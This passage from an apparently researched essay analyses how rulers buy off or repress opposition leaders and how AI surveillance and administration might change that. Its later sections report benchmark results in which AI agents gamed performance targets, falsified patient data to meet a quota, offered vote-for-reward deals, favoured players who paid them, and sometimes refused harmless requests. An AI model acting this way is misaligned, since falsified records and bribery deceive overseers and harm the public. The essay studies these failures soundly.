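This expected loss is greatest when *v* is 5. There is then about a 25% chance that her departure will be decisive, so she expects to lose about 1.23. If the ruler offers all ten leaders slightly more than that, they all leave, and he pays about 12.3 in total. That is less than the 15 it cost to buy the cheapest five at their exact prices, and he doesn't need to know anyone's price.

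Here too, the leaders must care only about whether the movement survives. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also assume that the buyer makes offers publicly, so each leader knows what the others have been offered. A ruler who wants to keep payments secret can't easily use them to convince each leader that the others are leaving.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier draft of the same work, discusses Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader convicted of jury tampering in 1964. Testimony in the case suggests that he tried to persuade jurors he had already bought the jury. A ruler could similarly spread a false rumour that some opposition leaders have given up, which could lower the price of buying those who remain.

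### Making opponents pay for each other

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) explains how a ruler may avoid paying at all. It is about rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who enriched himself while impoverishing what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People have to cooperate to remove such a ruler. If one group proposes removing him, he imposes punitive taxes on that group and gives the proceeds to the group whose help it needs. Both groups can foresee this, so neither makes the proposal, and he never has to collect the tax or pay the bribe.

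In the ten-leader example, the ruler might threaten to seize 15 from the first leader who calls a protest and use it to pay five of the others. The ruler in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can punish people as well as reward them, so his method combines co-optation with repression. Dal Bó's developer also relies on promised payments that never come due, but doesn't have to hurt anyone. In both models, an observer who added up the bribes paid would find almost nothing and might conclude that bribery wasn't needed.

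Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, had students in Australia and the United States play a related game. A leader could take 6 units from a victim. Half of that was lost, and the leader could give 1 of the remaining 3 to another player, the beneficiary. The leader failed only if the victim and the beneficiary both resisted, and resisting cost them money. A beneficiary who cared only about money would never resist.

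Leaders took money in 92.5% of the later rounds when players met new partners every round and couldn't communicate. The rate was 75.3% when the other two players could first privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, and below 45% when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds and could communicate.

The beneficiary's message mattered most. If the beneficiary didn't promise to resist, the two players resisted together successfully at most 4% of the time. If both promised, they succeeded 48% to 70% of the time, depending on how long groups stayed together. Cason and Mui later let players write whatever they liked, and successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% (*Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, 2015).

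Talking appears to help more than it would if people cared only about their own payoffs. Some beneficiaries were willing to give up money to stop the leader from robbing someone else, provided they thought the victim would resist too. But the students were playing for modest sums and risked only a smaller payment, so real organisers may be more cautious. The experiment also didn't test Dal Bó's offers, which would have given players a reason to leave regardless of what the others did.

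Leaders in Cason and Mui's 2012 experiment tended to punish disloyalty. In nine of the games that lasted eight rounds, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round. The leader then made that person the victim in eight of those nine games. In a version that hid who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, even though the players couldn't communicate.

Offering different people different terms may be especially useful against opponents who talk to each other. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008) reports an experiment in which a seller tried to keep out a competitor by signing buyers to exclusive contracts. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, communication between buyers made the contracts less effective and the terms more generous. When the seller could vary the terms and buyers could communicate, it kept the competitor out more often. Secret offers,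 however, weakened the seller. If political offers work similarly, personal pricing could be worth more than the 10 it saves in the example, but a ruler would have to give up some of that advantage to keep his offers private.

### Which costs would AI change?

AI would probably reduce some of the ruler's costs and leave others unchanged. Nobody has measured this for political payments, so the table gives judgements based on evidence from related tasks.

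| Cost | Likely effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leaders | Lowers it | Software can search more people and messages than officials can |
| Paying bystanders by mistake | Could lower or raise it | Better lists contain fewer bystanders, but cheap searches tempt the ruler to approach more people |
| Estimating prices | Lowers it a little | Predictions of how individuals will respond to a new situation are still weak |
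| Checking that leaders have left | Lowers it | Software can monitor their posts and contacts |
| The payments themselves | Mostly leaves them alone | A leader who wants 5 still wants 5 |
| Replacing one set of paid leaders with another | Mostly leaves it alone | The grievance remains |
| People posing as leaders | May raise it | They can learn what attracts the system's attention, and use AI to imitate it |
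| Making promises believable | Leaves it alone | The ruler can still break them |
| Keeping the scheme secret | Raises it | The system needs records of targets, offers and replies |
| Building and running the system | Adds a new cost | The ruler needs data, computers and engineers |

Identifying the leaders could be enough to change the ruler's decision. With a list on which one in four people is a leader, he chooses reform, because payments would cost 175. With an accurate list, payments would cost 25, so he should be willing to spend up to 75 a year on a system that produces such a list. Learning everyone's price as well would be worth only another 10 in the first year.

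Replacement then raises his costs whether or not he uses AI. The system may still help him if it finds new leaders before they have many followers, when they might accept less. If each accepted 1, his bill would grow by only 5 a year and wouldn't pass 100 until year nineteen. But emerging leaders are much harder to tell apart from other recent members, so he would probably pay many people who would never have led anything.

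Better monitoring could also make the cheaper schemes practical. Dal Bó's developer needs to know how each neighbour voted, and a ruler who could reliably see which organisers had gone quiet would be closer to knowing this. Cason and Mui's results suggest that he would also gain from knowing who had resisted. Cason and Mui argue that leaders have a reason to make their subordinates' communications observable, and mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to register under their real names.

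AI may also lower the cost of reform. If much of the 100 would be spent on running a health service or processing benefit claims, automation might save more on reform than on bribes. AI's effect on the ruler's choice depends on which cost falls faster.

### What the ruler gives up

Some reforms, such as a commercial law that encourages merchants to trade, also raise revenue, which the example has so far left out. If a reform cost 100 and raised revenue by 90, its net cost would be 10, less than the cheapest set of payments to the five leaders. A ruler who relies on oil revenue would gain less from such a reform, as Gandhi and Przeworski's model also implies.

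The public may lose far more than the ruler saves. Dal Bó shows that a group can accept an outsider's proposal even when its members together lose more than the outsider gains. Even if the reform were worth 1,000 a year to the population, the ruler would still save 85 by paying the leaders 15, because he would bear the cost of the reform and get little of the benefit.

Buying off critics can also deprive a ruler of information. An organiser who complains about dirty water tells the government where the water is dirty and perhaps which official stole the money for the pipes. Surveillance may reveal that people are angry but not how to fix the problem. If the ruler ignores the problem and the cost of fixing it rises 10% a year, a reform that would have cost 100 will cost about 195 after seven years.

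A successful reform may produce consent that lasts after people stop noticing the spending, whereas payments end when the money runs out. If new leaders had appeared every year and the ruler ran out of money in year seven, he could face 35 experienced organisers at once, with the original grievance still unresolved. Some would have lost their followers by then, and others might be too compromised to return, but he couldn't count on that.

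Reform doesn't guarantee peace either, since protesters may stay on the streets after a concession. A structural reform could also make the ruler more likely to lose office, and the figure of 100 doesn't include that risk. If he valued his office at 1,000 and thought the reform would add 10 percentage points to his chance of losing it each year, the reform's expected annual cost to him would rise from 100 to 200.

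But the ruler can also lose office over bribes, as Fujimori did. If he values his office at 1,000, an 8.5% annual chance of a scandal that removes him adds an expected cost of 85 a year, which brings a scheme costing 15 a year up to the original 100. An AI system that saved him 10 a year by setting a separate price for each person would not be worth buying if its records raised that chance by more than one percentage point.

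## Would a ruler with better information co-opt more or repress more?

A ruler has to know who an organiser is to buy her off, and the same information lets him arrest her. In the example above, paying the cheapest five leaders costs 15 a year. If jailing them cost 5 and made no one else angrier, he would have little reason to pay them.

Xu argues that a ruler who knows more about his opponents will repress more and spend less on keeping the public content. Without surveillance, he can't tell who would join an uprising, because people hide their true preferences.

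Xu divides opponents into radicals, who may start a protest, and moderates, who may join it. Large protests usually need both. Moderates cost less to satisfy, so a ruler who can't tell the two apart can co-opt nonexclusively by providing public goods, such as clinics, for everyone. The radicals use the clinics too and keep opposing him, but they now have few people to lead. If the police can identify the radicals, the ruler can arrest or threaten them instead and spend less on everyone else.

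Suppose a town has 10,000 discontented people, of whom 100 are radicals. A clinic that would keep the moderates at home costs $1 million, and each arrest costs $2,000. If half of the people the police pick out are radicals, the police can catch all 100 with 200 arrests, for $400,000. If only one in ten is a radical, they need 1,000 arrests, for $2 million, and the clinic is cheaper. Arrests become cheaper than the clinic once more than one in five of the people picked out are radicals. The calibration dilemma also applies here because wrongful arrests anger people, so the ruler probably needs a more accurate system than that before switching to arrests.

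### The Golden Shield Project

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase built population databases, tools for monitoring websites, and identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The police keep a separate list of people they consider a threat to stability. If a petitioner on the list books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

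The system reached some places before others. About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, won ministry awards for completing the first phase by 2005. Xu treated the other 280 or so as unfinished and used data from 1994 to 2007 to compare how county spending changed in the two groups.

Counties with a finished system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicted. A second method, which controls for each county's spending the year before, gives 3.6%. Xu treats these as upper and lower bounds.

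Spending on other services grew more slowly in the counties with finished systems. The table shows the estimated difference per county.

| Type of spending | Difference once the system was finished |
|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors and courts | 29 million yuan more |
| Welfare | 31 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 10 million yuan less |
| Education | 4 million yuan less (no clear effect) |

The welfare shortfalls exceed the extra security spending by about 60%. Xu therefore doubts that counties cut back on welfare only because they had to pay for more police. The central government funded most of the surveillance system, so its cost doesn't explain the shortfalls either.

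To study arrests, Xu used the second phase, in which 660 pilot counties completed their camera systems between 2008 and 2012. A US congressional commission's database of political prisoners in China has 4,531 usable cases between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. This is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 across all counties, but it amounts to only about 60 extra recorded prisoners a year across the pilot counties. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or people may have learned to avoid surveillance.

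The evidence on arrests fits the theory better than the evidence on public services. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but no clear difference in the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Xu also reports smaller harvests and treats them as a sign of lower agricultural spending. But city cameras have no obvious connection to farming, and harvests may have shrunk because the pilot counties were urbanising faster.

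The spending results also cover only two years after the first phase, and local police budgets pay for fighting ordinary crime as well as dissent. The system was mostly databases and keyword searches at that stage. Modern AI can extract much more from the same data, but we can't tell from Xu's figures how much further it would push a government towards arrests.

### Arrests or private offers?

Xu mainly compares arrests with public goods. A ruler who can identify radicals could also try to buy off each of them, but Xu gives four reasons why the ruler would usually prefer to arrest them. The total cost of payments rises with each recipient, radicals cost more to buy off than to imprison, people who get nothing resent those who are paid, and either side can break the deal.

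The cost per person matters much less to a ruler who wants to buy five organisers than to one who wants to buy a whole city. AI that shortens the list of people to pay would weaken this objection further. It would help less with the price of radicals, because finding a committed opponent doesn't lower her price, and the police can use the same software to arrest her. But the person who holds a movement together may be a treasurer, or a student who keeps two groups in touch, with quite moderate views. Giving someone like that a job could be better for the ruler than an arrest that brings more people onto the streets.

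Xu bases the point about resentment on Pan's study of welfare payments, which were public. Private offers would avoid that resentment as long as they stayed secret.

AI would solve only half of the commitment problem. The ruler could use it to monitor an organiser's posts and contacts and stop paying her if she returned to politics, but she would have no similar way to make him keep paying. Once she had lost her followers, he could also arrest her at less risk.

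A ruler can also combine an offer with a threat. Suppose an organiser would normally want $20,000 to leave her movement. If staying now carries a 50% chance of a prison sentence that she would pay $30,000 to avoid, staying becomes $15,000 worse for her, and her minimum price falls to $5,000. An observer who saw only the payment would think the ruler had co-opted her cheaply, and would miss the threat that had lowered her price. Better surveillance could therefore lead to more payments and more repression at once.

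Xu can't rule out that something like this happened in China. Surveillance might have helped officials direct benefits to particular people, which could also have reduced total welfare spending. Xu replies that arrests increased, but officials could have been arresting some opponents and paying others. The welfare figures include subsistence allowances, and Pan found that officials directed some of these to people they considered a threat. If a county replaced a broad programme with payments to a few such people, Xu's data would show only a fall in welfare spending.

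Venezuela's government has used personal data for both purposes, with Maisanta to punish opponents and later Patria to hand out rewards.

Xu also limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large resource incomes. A government with plenty of oil money may not need to choose between funding clinics, making payments and arresting people.

### Parliaments as a source of information

In *A Dictator’s Toolkit*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014) found that dictators who co-opt people through parties and a legislature tend to censor less but torture and imprison more. They argue that these institutions draw opponents out of the general public, so the ruler can identify them, monitor them and judge how popular they are. He then has less need for broad restrictions that annoy everyone. But the people he has let in may use their positions to build a following and overthrow him, so he has more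 reason to use force against them individually.

On this account, a seat in parliament both rewards an opponent and helps the ruler monitor him. If AI can provide the same information, the ruler has one less reason to offer the seat. The ruler might still want to co-opt the opponent, but a private payment would be less likely to give the opponent the kind of platform that a ministry gave Wade in Senegal.

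Information from institutions such as elections may also help a ruler refuse concessions. *Unsurprising Protests* (Johansen 2025), a preprint, studied 15,650 country-months in autocracies. It found that larger protests were more likely to win concessions, but the effect was weaker where such institutions gave the regime information about the opposition's size and preferences. A ruler who already knows that 200,000 people in the capital oppose him learns little when 50,000 of them protest, while one who thought he was popular may panic and give way.

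Johansen didn't measure surveillance, and regimes that hold elections may be better able to wait out a protest for other reasons. If AI surveillance has the same effect, though, protesters will find it harder to win concessions through numbers alone. The ruler might then pay their leaders, arrest them or let the protest end on its own.

Digital tools don't seem to have replaced older forms of repression. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that dictatorships that relied more on digital repression, such as online censorship and surveillance, faced a lower risk of protest. They also tortured and imprisoned people more. The paper concludes that governments use the new tools to make their existing methods more effective.

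Their paper also describes a possible use in co-optation. Chinese cities that link different agencies' databases can adjust a person's access to jobs, education or travel according to their behaviour. For example, someone who criticises the government online might lose the right to rent a flat without a deposit. Officials can use the same system to reward and punish people, but this example is only an illustration, and the paper's statistical results concern repression.

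### Does AI reduce unrest?

The best evidence on AI comes from Chinese police purchases of face recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local police bought more of it in the three months after political unrest. They couldn't test whether it worked by simply comparing places with more and less of it, because the police had bought it where there was already unrest.

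The researchers used the weather instead, because some weather makes unrest more likely and the police can't influence it. Weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more face-recognition AI. An increase of one standard deviation in this AI, which is a fairly large difference between places, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both the AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

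AI bought by other parts of local government had no clear effect either. This makes it less likely that places with more police AI were calmer just because they had competent officials or liked new technology. Only the weather was random, so the police forces that bought AI may still have differed in other ways.

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest but not what the police did to prevent it. They mention that police can identify new faces in a protest, track people or deter them from coming, and that predictions could help an autocrat provide "targeted sticks and carrots". The results are evidence that AI helps with political control, but don't separate the effect of arrests from that of any private offers.

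New technology also helps the people a government is trying to control. In Dragu and Lupu's *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), a government decides how much effort to put into stopping opponents before they organise, and the opponents decide how much to put into mobilising. Better technology makes both easier. In every version of the model, it leads the government to repress more. This is true even if only the opposition benefits from the technology, because the government expects more trouble and acts earlier.

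The effect on the government's survival is less certain. For example, let *t* be the level of technology. The government chooses *r*, the chance that it stops the opposition from organising, at a cost of *r*²/(2*t*). The opposition chooses *p*, the chance that it brings down the government if it organises, at a cost of *p*²/(2*t*). If holding power is worth 1 to each side, the government's best choice is *r* = *tp* and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving these together gives the following results.

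| Level of technology | Chance the government stops the opposition early | Chance an organised opposition wins | Overall chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

As technology improves, this government first becomes less secure and then much more secure. Nobody knows where today's AI would fall in that progression, and the pattern would change if the technology helped one side more than the other.

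In Dragu and Lupu's model, the government can't offer anyone a job or a payment. If it could, and AI reduced the cost of successful offers by more than it reduced the cost of arrests, the government might repress less than the model predicts. The model is still useful for judging evidence from real countries. It implies that governments may shoot fewer protesters because they have already prevented the protests. Widespread private offers could also prevent protests, so an observer who saw only quiet streets couldn't tell which method the government had used.

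### What Iran fell back on

Iran's government has extensive surveillance, but, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, its street cameras did not stop the protests of January 2026. According to UN News (2026), the protests began on 28 December after the currency collapsed and had spread to at least 46 cities by the start of their third week.

On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off internet and mobile connections. The shutdown made it harder for protesters to coordinate, but it also stopped many of the online messages and posts that digital surveillance relies on. Some small and medium-sized businesses lost 80% or 90% of their income, according to a UN report summarised in HRANA's *UN Special Rapporteur* (2026).

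The killing required many people to carry it out. Amnesty International found that Revolutionary Guards, Basij militia members, police and plain-clothes agents shot at protesters from streets and rooftops. Most of the deaths occurred on 8 and 9 January. Security forces also entered hospitals and seized lists of patients, so they were still using paper records or their equivalent to find protesters.

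The government put the death toll at 3,117. HRANA, a human rights news agency, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by mid-February, including 214 members of the security forces, and was reviewing another 11,744. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll may have exceeded 30,000, which is at the high end of estimates. The UN's fact-finding mission called the crackdown the deadliest against protesters since the 1979 revolution, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026).

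The authorities then went after the survivors, referring more than 10,500 people for prosecution by mid-February. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes televised confessions and threats against the families of critics living abroad. Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) cites a rights group's count of at least 121 death sentences over the protests.

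Xu expects a ruler with good surveillance to keep most repression quiet, because visible repression makes people hide their views. Iran's government repressed people openly, but Xu's theory is about preventing unrest in stable dictatorships, and Iran was no longer stable by January. The United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so the later arrests and executions were partly a response to war.

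Iran is also weak evidence on whether a richer surveillance state would have chosen co-optation. The government was short of money, and many protesters wanted a fundamental change in how the country was governed, which no job or subsidy would have given them. The crackdown is better evidence that Iran's rulers still depended on soldiers and police despite their surveillance. The Revolutionary Guards run a large business empire, so the regime had given some of its most valuable rewards to the forces it relied on to shoot protesters.

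### If a ruler needs fewer people

Dictators still need soldiers to fight, officials to administer the country and workers to keep the economy running, and these people can refuse. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989 after the army changed sides. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could remove this limit on a ruler's power. AI systems that were better than human experts at these jobs, and loyal to one person, could replace these people. Strikes would then do less damage, and the ruler could discard the supporters who had helped him take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* also warn about what may happen when those in power no longer depend on other people.

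There are small signs of this already. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Sania and colleagues note that AI greatly reduces the labour needed for mass surveillance. But replacing some patrol officers is very different from replacing an army, and Forethought's argument is about systems much more capable than those the police bought.

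The effect on co-optation depends on whom AI replaces. If it replaces workers but not soldiers, the ruler no longer needs the public's cooperation to generate income, but the public can still rebel. In Gandhi and Przeworski's model, such a dictator makes smaller policy concessions and shares more rents. For example, he would be less inclined to grant merchants a commercial law and more inclined to give their leader a ministry.

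If AI also replaces soldiers and police, a rebellion becomes less likely to succeed, and the ruler has less reason to offer anything to opponents or his own supporters. In the earlier selectorate example, a ruler who needed only 100 supporters instead of 1,000 would pay them $100,000 in total instead of $1 million.

AI could also remove some of the reasons rulers now have for avoiding mass violence. Xu lists these reasons as sanctions, lower productivity, popular backlash and splits within the elite. A shutdown that keeps people from working would matter less to a ruler whose income came from automated industries, and he wouldn't have to worry that an automated army would split. Other countries could still impose sanctions.

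He would still depend on people to supply the AI's chips and electricity and to maintain it, and the engineers who control it could become as dangerous to him as generals are now. Forethought warns that developers could make an AI secretly loyal to someone other than its apparent master. A ruler who feared this might pay the engineers extremely well or give them a share of power. He would then have co-opted a new elite, while everyone else would have less to bargain with.

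### What oil states do with their money

A ruler who grew rich from AI might also find it easier to pay people than to fight them. Oil states are the closest comparison, since their governments can earn large incomes without employing or taxing much of the population.

Some authoritarian rulers have spent heavily on keeping people content. During the Arab Spring in 2011, Saudi Arabia banned demonstrations and announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, salaries, jobs and other benefits. The package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so the same money rewarded citizens and strengthened the government's ability to repress them.

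In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. He suggested that governments use it both to keep taxes low and patronage high and to build up their security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the main finding in 2011. They followed countries over a much longer period and found little sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Countries that depend on oil may have been less democratic for other reasons.

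Even if oil revenue helps autocrats survive, it doesn't buy everyone's loyalty. In Kuwait, as described earlier, higher oil revenue was associated with only slightly more support for the government in parliament. Muammar Gaddafi had plenty of oil money, but a NATO-backed uprising overthrew him in Libya in 2011. The amount available per person also matters, and Kuwait has far fewer citizens to satisfy than Nigeria. A country that has to buy its AI from foreign companies may gain no new income to share.

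Greater wealth would make small threats worth paying off. If a ruler values his office at 1,000, spending 15 a year on five opposition leaders makes sense only if it cuts his annual chance of losing power by at least 1.5 percentage points. If AI made the office worth 10,000, a cut of 0.15 points would be enough. But the leaders could also see that he was richer, and those who still had a chance of taking power would ask for more. He could afford arrests just as easily.

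Oil states can afford these payments but still need human soldiers, so they are only a limited guide to a state that doesn't. If a Saudi king stopped paying public salaries, he would have to worry about how the police and army would react, because many of the people losing money would be their relatives. A ruler with an automated army could afford to be more generous than the king, but he could also stop paying whenever he liked.

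## Would an AI administrator buy off critics unprompted, and what could prevent it?

A government might also buy off its critics by accident if it gives an AI system the wrong target. Suppose a city gives an AI system a budget and tells it to reduce unrest as cheaply as possible. The city measures unrest by counting protests and complaints, and most of the complaints are about dirty water. The system could have the pipes repaired, which would take a year, or find city jobs for the two residents who organise the complaints, which would lower the count within days. If it chooses the jobs, it will have co-opted two critics without being told to.

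For this to happen, a government must give an AI system such a target and the power to spend money. Paying organisers must be a cheaper way to lower the count than solving the problem. The system must pursue a lower count even when this defeats the city's purpose, and it must come up with private inducements by itself. No government is known to have run such a system, and no published experiment appears to test the whole argument. The evidence for each step comes from other settings.

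### Would the target favour payments?

Governments already use AI for narrow tasks in procurement, compliance and public administration (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026, *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*). In 2025, Albania named an AI system, Diella, as a minister to fight corruption in public contracts. These roles are still much more limited than deciding how to calm unrest in a city.

Human officials already work under similar targets. Chinese local officials have long faced penalties when residents take petitions to higher authorities, which helps explain why the county in Jiangxi kept raising its veterans' payments. The idea that an AI system would respond to the target in the same way is based on an analogy with these officials.

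Payments can lower the complaint count more than repairs do, depending on how long the city keeps counting. Say residents file 100 complaints a week. Repairing the pipes changes nothing for a year and then cuts complaints to 10 a week, while hiring the two organisers cuts them to 20 a week immediately. After one year, residents have filed 5,200 complaints if the city chose repairs and 1,040 if it hired the organisers. If nobody replaces the organisers, hiring keeps the lower total until the end of year nine, when the two are equal. But if new organisers bring complaints back to 100 a week in the second year, repairs have the lower total by the end of that year. A system that predicted this and planned several years ahead would repair the pipes, at least if it could afford to.

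### Do AI systems chase the measure?

AI systems sometimes score well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to track, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that AI agents did this in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily by trial and error, had the highest rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, notes that a sibling model without that training had a rate of only 0.6%, and warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate.

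Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave 12 models 40 simulated office tasks, each with a performance target and rules to follow. In one task, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the other 25 patients' test results to make them qualify, and described this as correcting the data.

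Nine of the 12 models deliberately broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok 4.20 did so in 63%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Every task came in two versions, one that ordered the model to reach the target and one that only stated the target. The milder wording helped less than one might expect, and Grok still broke the rules in 56% of those runs. When asked afterwards, most of the models that misbehaved usually recognised their conduct as unethical, so ignorance of the rules wasn't the main cause of their failures.

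These rates don't predict how often models misbehave in real jobs. Li and colleagues built loopholes into the tasks, and other AI models judged the results without human checks. Small changes in context also changed the rates greatly. Models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in fewer than 5% when preparing a very similar grant application. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents told to maximise profit, with no fixed target, showed no misconduct.

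The clinical trial example also suggests that a system able to edit the complaints database could meet the city's target by deleting complaints or marking them as resolved, without paying anyone. Evidence that AI systems game measures therefore doesn't show that they would choose bribery. An administrator might buy off organisers mainly when it couldn't falsify the count, for example because the city counted protests using its own cameras.

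### Do AI agents offer bribes?

AI agents have traded favours in several simulations. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents contribute to a common fund under an elected manager who could reward and punish them. When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen models offered private deals, such as rewards for votes. When it was paid, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models also offered them, and only GPT-4o did not.

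The agents had a commitment problem too. The two sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. In groups where all the agents used the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections, partly because challengers split the vote.

But the instructions told candidates they could send private deal messages before a vote, and told every agent to maximise its own earnings. Because the agents had been offered this tactic, their use of it is weaker evidence than if they had thought of it themselves. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes payments to legislators in the rules of its simulated parliament.

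S P and Kumaraguru had AI agents run imaginary governments in roles such as the treasury and parliament. An AI judge flagged bribery, embezzlement or similar abuses in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the system of government, but each combination had only 8 to 12 runs. The judge flagged passages of text rather than individual agents' decisions. One example in its instructions describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers, so a flagged run need not mean that an AI official paid anyone.

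An AI official might also accept bribes. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which an AI leader could fine players who didn't contribute to a common fund, and players could offer the leader money. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the leader and was told only to maximise its own earnings, it fined non-contributors an average of 1.8 points if they offered money and 7.7 if they didn't. Leaders told to put the group first were also more lenient towards players who offered money. In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, players hardly ever offered the leader money. If the city's system behaved like GPT-5.6 Luna, the company that polluted the water might be able to bribe the system before it approached the organisers.

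None of these agents had to choose between solving a public problem and privately paying the people who complained about it. The claim that an administrator would think of such payments unprompted is therefore the most speculative part of the argument. Language models are trained on plenty of political history and could easily learn the tactic from it. But developers also train them to avoid bribery, and Claude Opus 4.7's record suggests that such training can work.

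### Could better instructions prevent it?

The city could forbid its system to offer private inducements. It would have to define them broadly enough to cover a contract for an organiser's brother, but not so broadly that the system couldn't compensate a family whose child had become ill from the water. The system might also break the ban, as models broke explicit rules in Li and colleagues' tests. S P and Kumaraguru gave their AI officials a short charter that began "No bribes". They conclude that light safeguards of this kind help in some settings but don't reliably prevent severe abuses, although they give no figures comparing runs with and without the charter.

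A payment system that rejects any transfer without a published legal basis would be safer than instructing the model not to make such transfers, because it would work even if the model didn't follow the instruction. The model could still find other ways to reduce the number of complaints, such as making the complaint form harder to use.

The city could instead count resolved grievances. This would work fairly well for dirty water if an independent laboratory tested the supply. It would work badly if the system decided when a grievance was resolved, since it could close cases as freely as MiniMax-M2.7 edited patient records. Asking residents to confirm each case would help, but in an autocracy they might say yes out of fear. An administrator working for the president also couldn't resolve the grievance that he won't leave office.

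Another safeguard would be to make every offer public. Baltaji and Varshney tested something similar by showing players everyone's past contributions and offers to the leader, the leader's responses, and the fines. In some games, one player never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. The table shows how disclosure changed the whole group's earnings in those games.

| What the leader was told to do | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
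|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own earnings | 15% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 12% lower | 6% lower |
| Put the group's earnings first | No clear change | 9% lower |

In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, other players responded to disclosure by offering the leader much more money. Much like citizens of an autocracy, they could see that paying worked and had no way to remove the leader. Without the player who never contributed, disclosure had no clear effect on earnings in four of the six comparisons, lowered them in one and raised them in the other. Because players saw all the information at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of revealing payments from that of revealing who hadn't contributed.

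Seyedin and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When everyone could see whom the manager punished, the Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents contributed what they had promised. Qwen agents broke about a fifth of their promises whether or not punishments were visible.

A rule that made every offer public would still do little against cabinet appointments, which already depend on publicity to divide an opposition.

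Finally, a person could approve each payment. Sania and colleagues found that in some of the state AI systems they studied, staff followed the required procedures so poorly that human oversight became meaningless. An official whose promotion depended on the unrest figures would also have little reason to reject a payment that lowered them.

### Would AI models refuse a ruler's request?

A ruler who wants to buy off critics can ask an AI model to help, and some developers have rules against this. According to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibited profiling people or scoring them by their social behaviour.

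Martorell and colleagues tested how 24 models from American and Chinese developers respond to requests for help with gaining power in ways that leave others with less. On average, the models refused 24% of these requests. They refused 41% when a whole society would lose power but only 14% when one person would. A request to win over a single organiser might look more like the requests that affect one person.

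The models also refused 20% of a comparison set of requests that didn't affect anyone's power, so much of their reluctance may be general caution. Many of the power requests concerned everyday settings such as workplaces and markets. None named a method, so a model that helped with them might still refuse an explicit request to arrange a bribe.

Some models more firmly resist requests that sound openly authoritarian. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios, including a request to use face recognition to disrupt protests and identify their organisers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

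All five models complied with almost every request that Hall presented as a routine change to existing software, even though the code made the authoritarian purpose fairly obvious. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database. Government engineers normally work this way, so they might never have to ask a model directly for help buying off a movement. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked the scores against human ratings.

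Other tests also found uneven results. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that most of the 17 models tested would help with authoritarian states' propaganda operations abroad at least some of the time. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post by Live in the Future, reports that in a version of Hall's test with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

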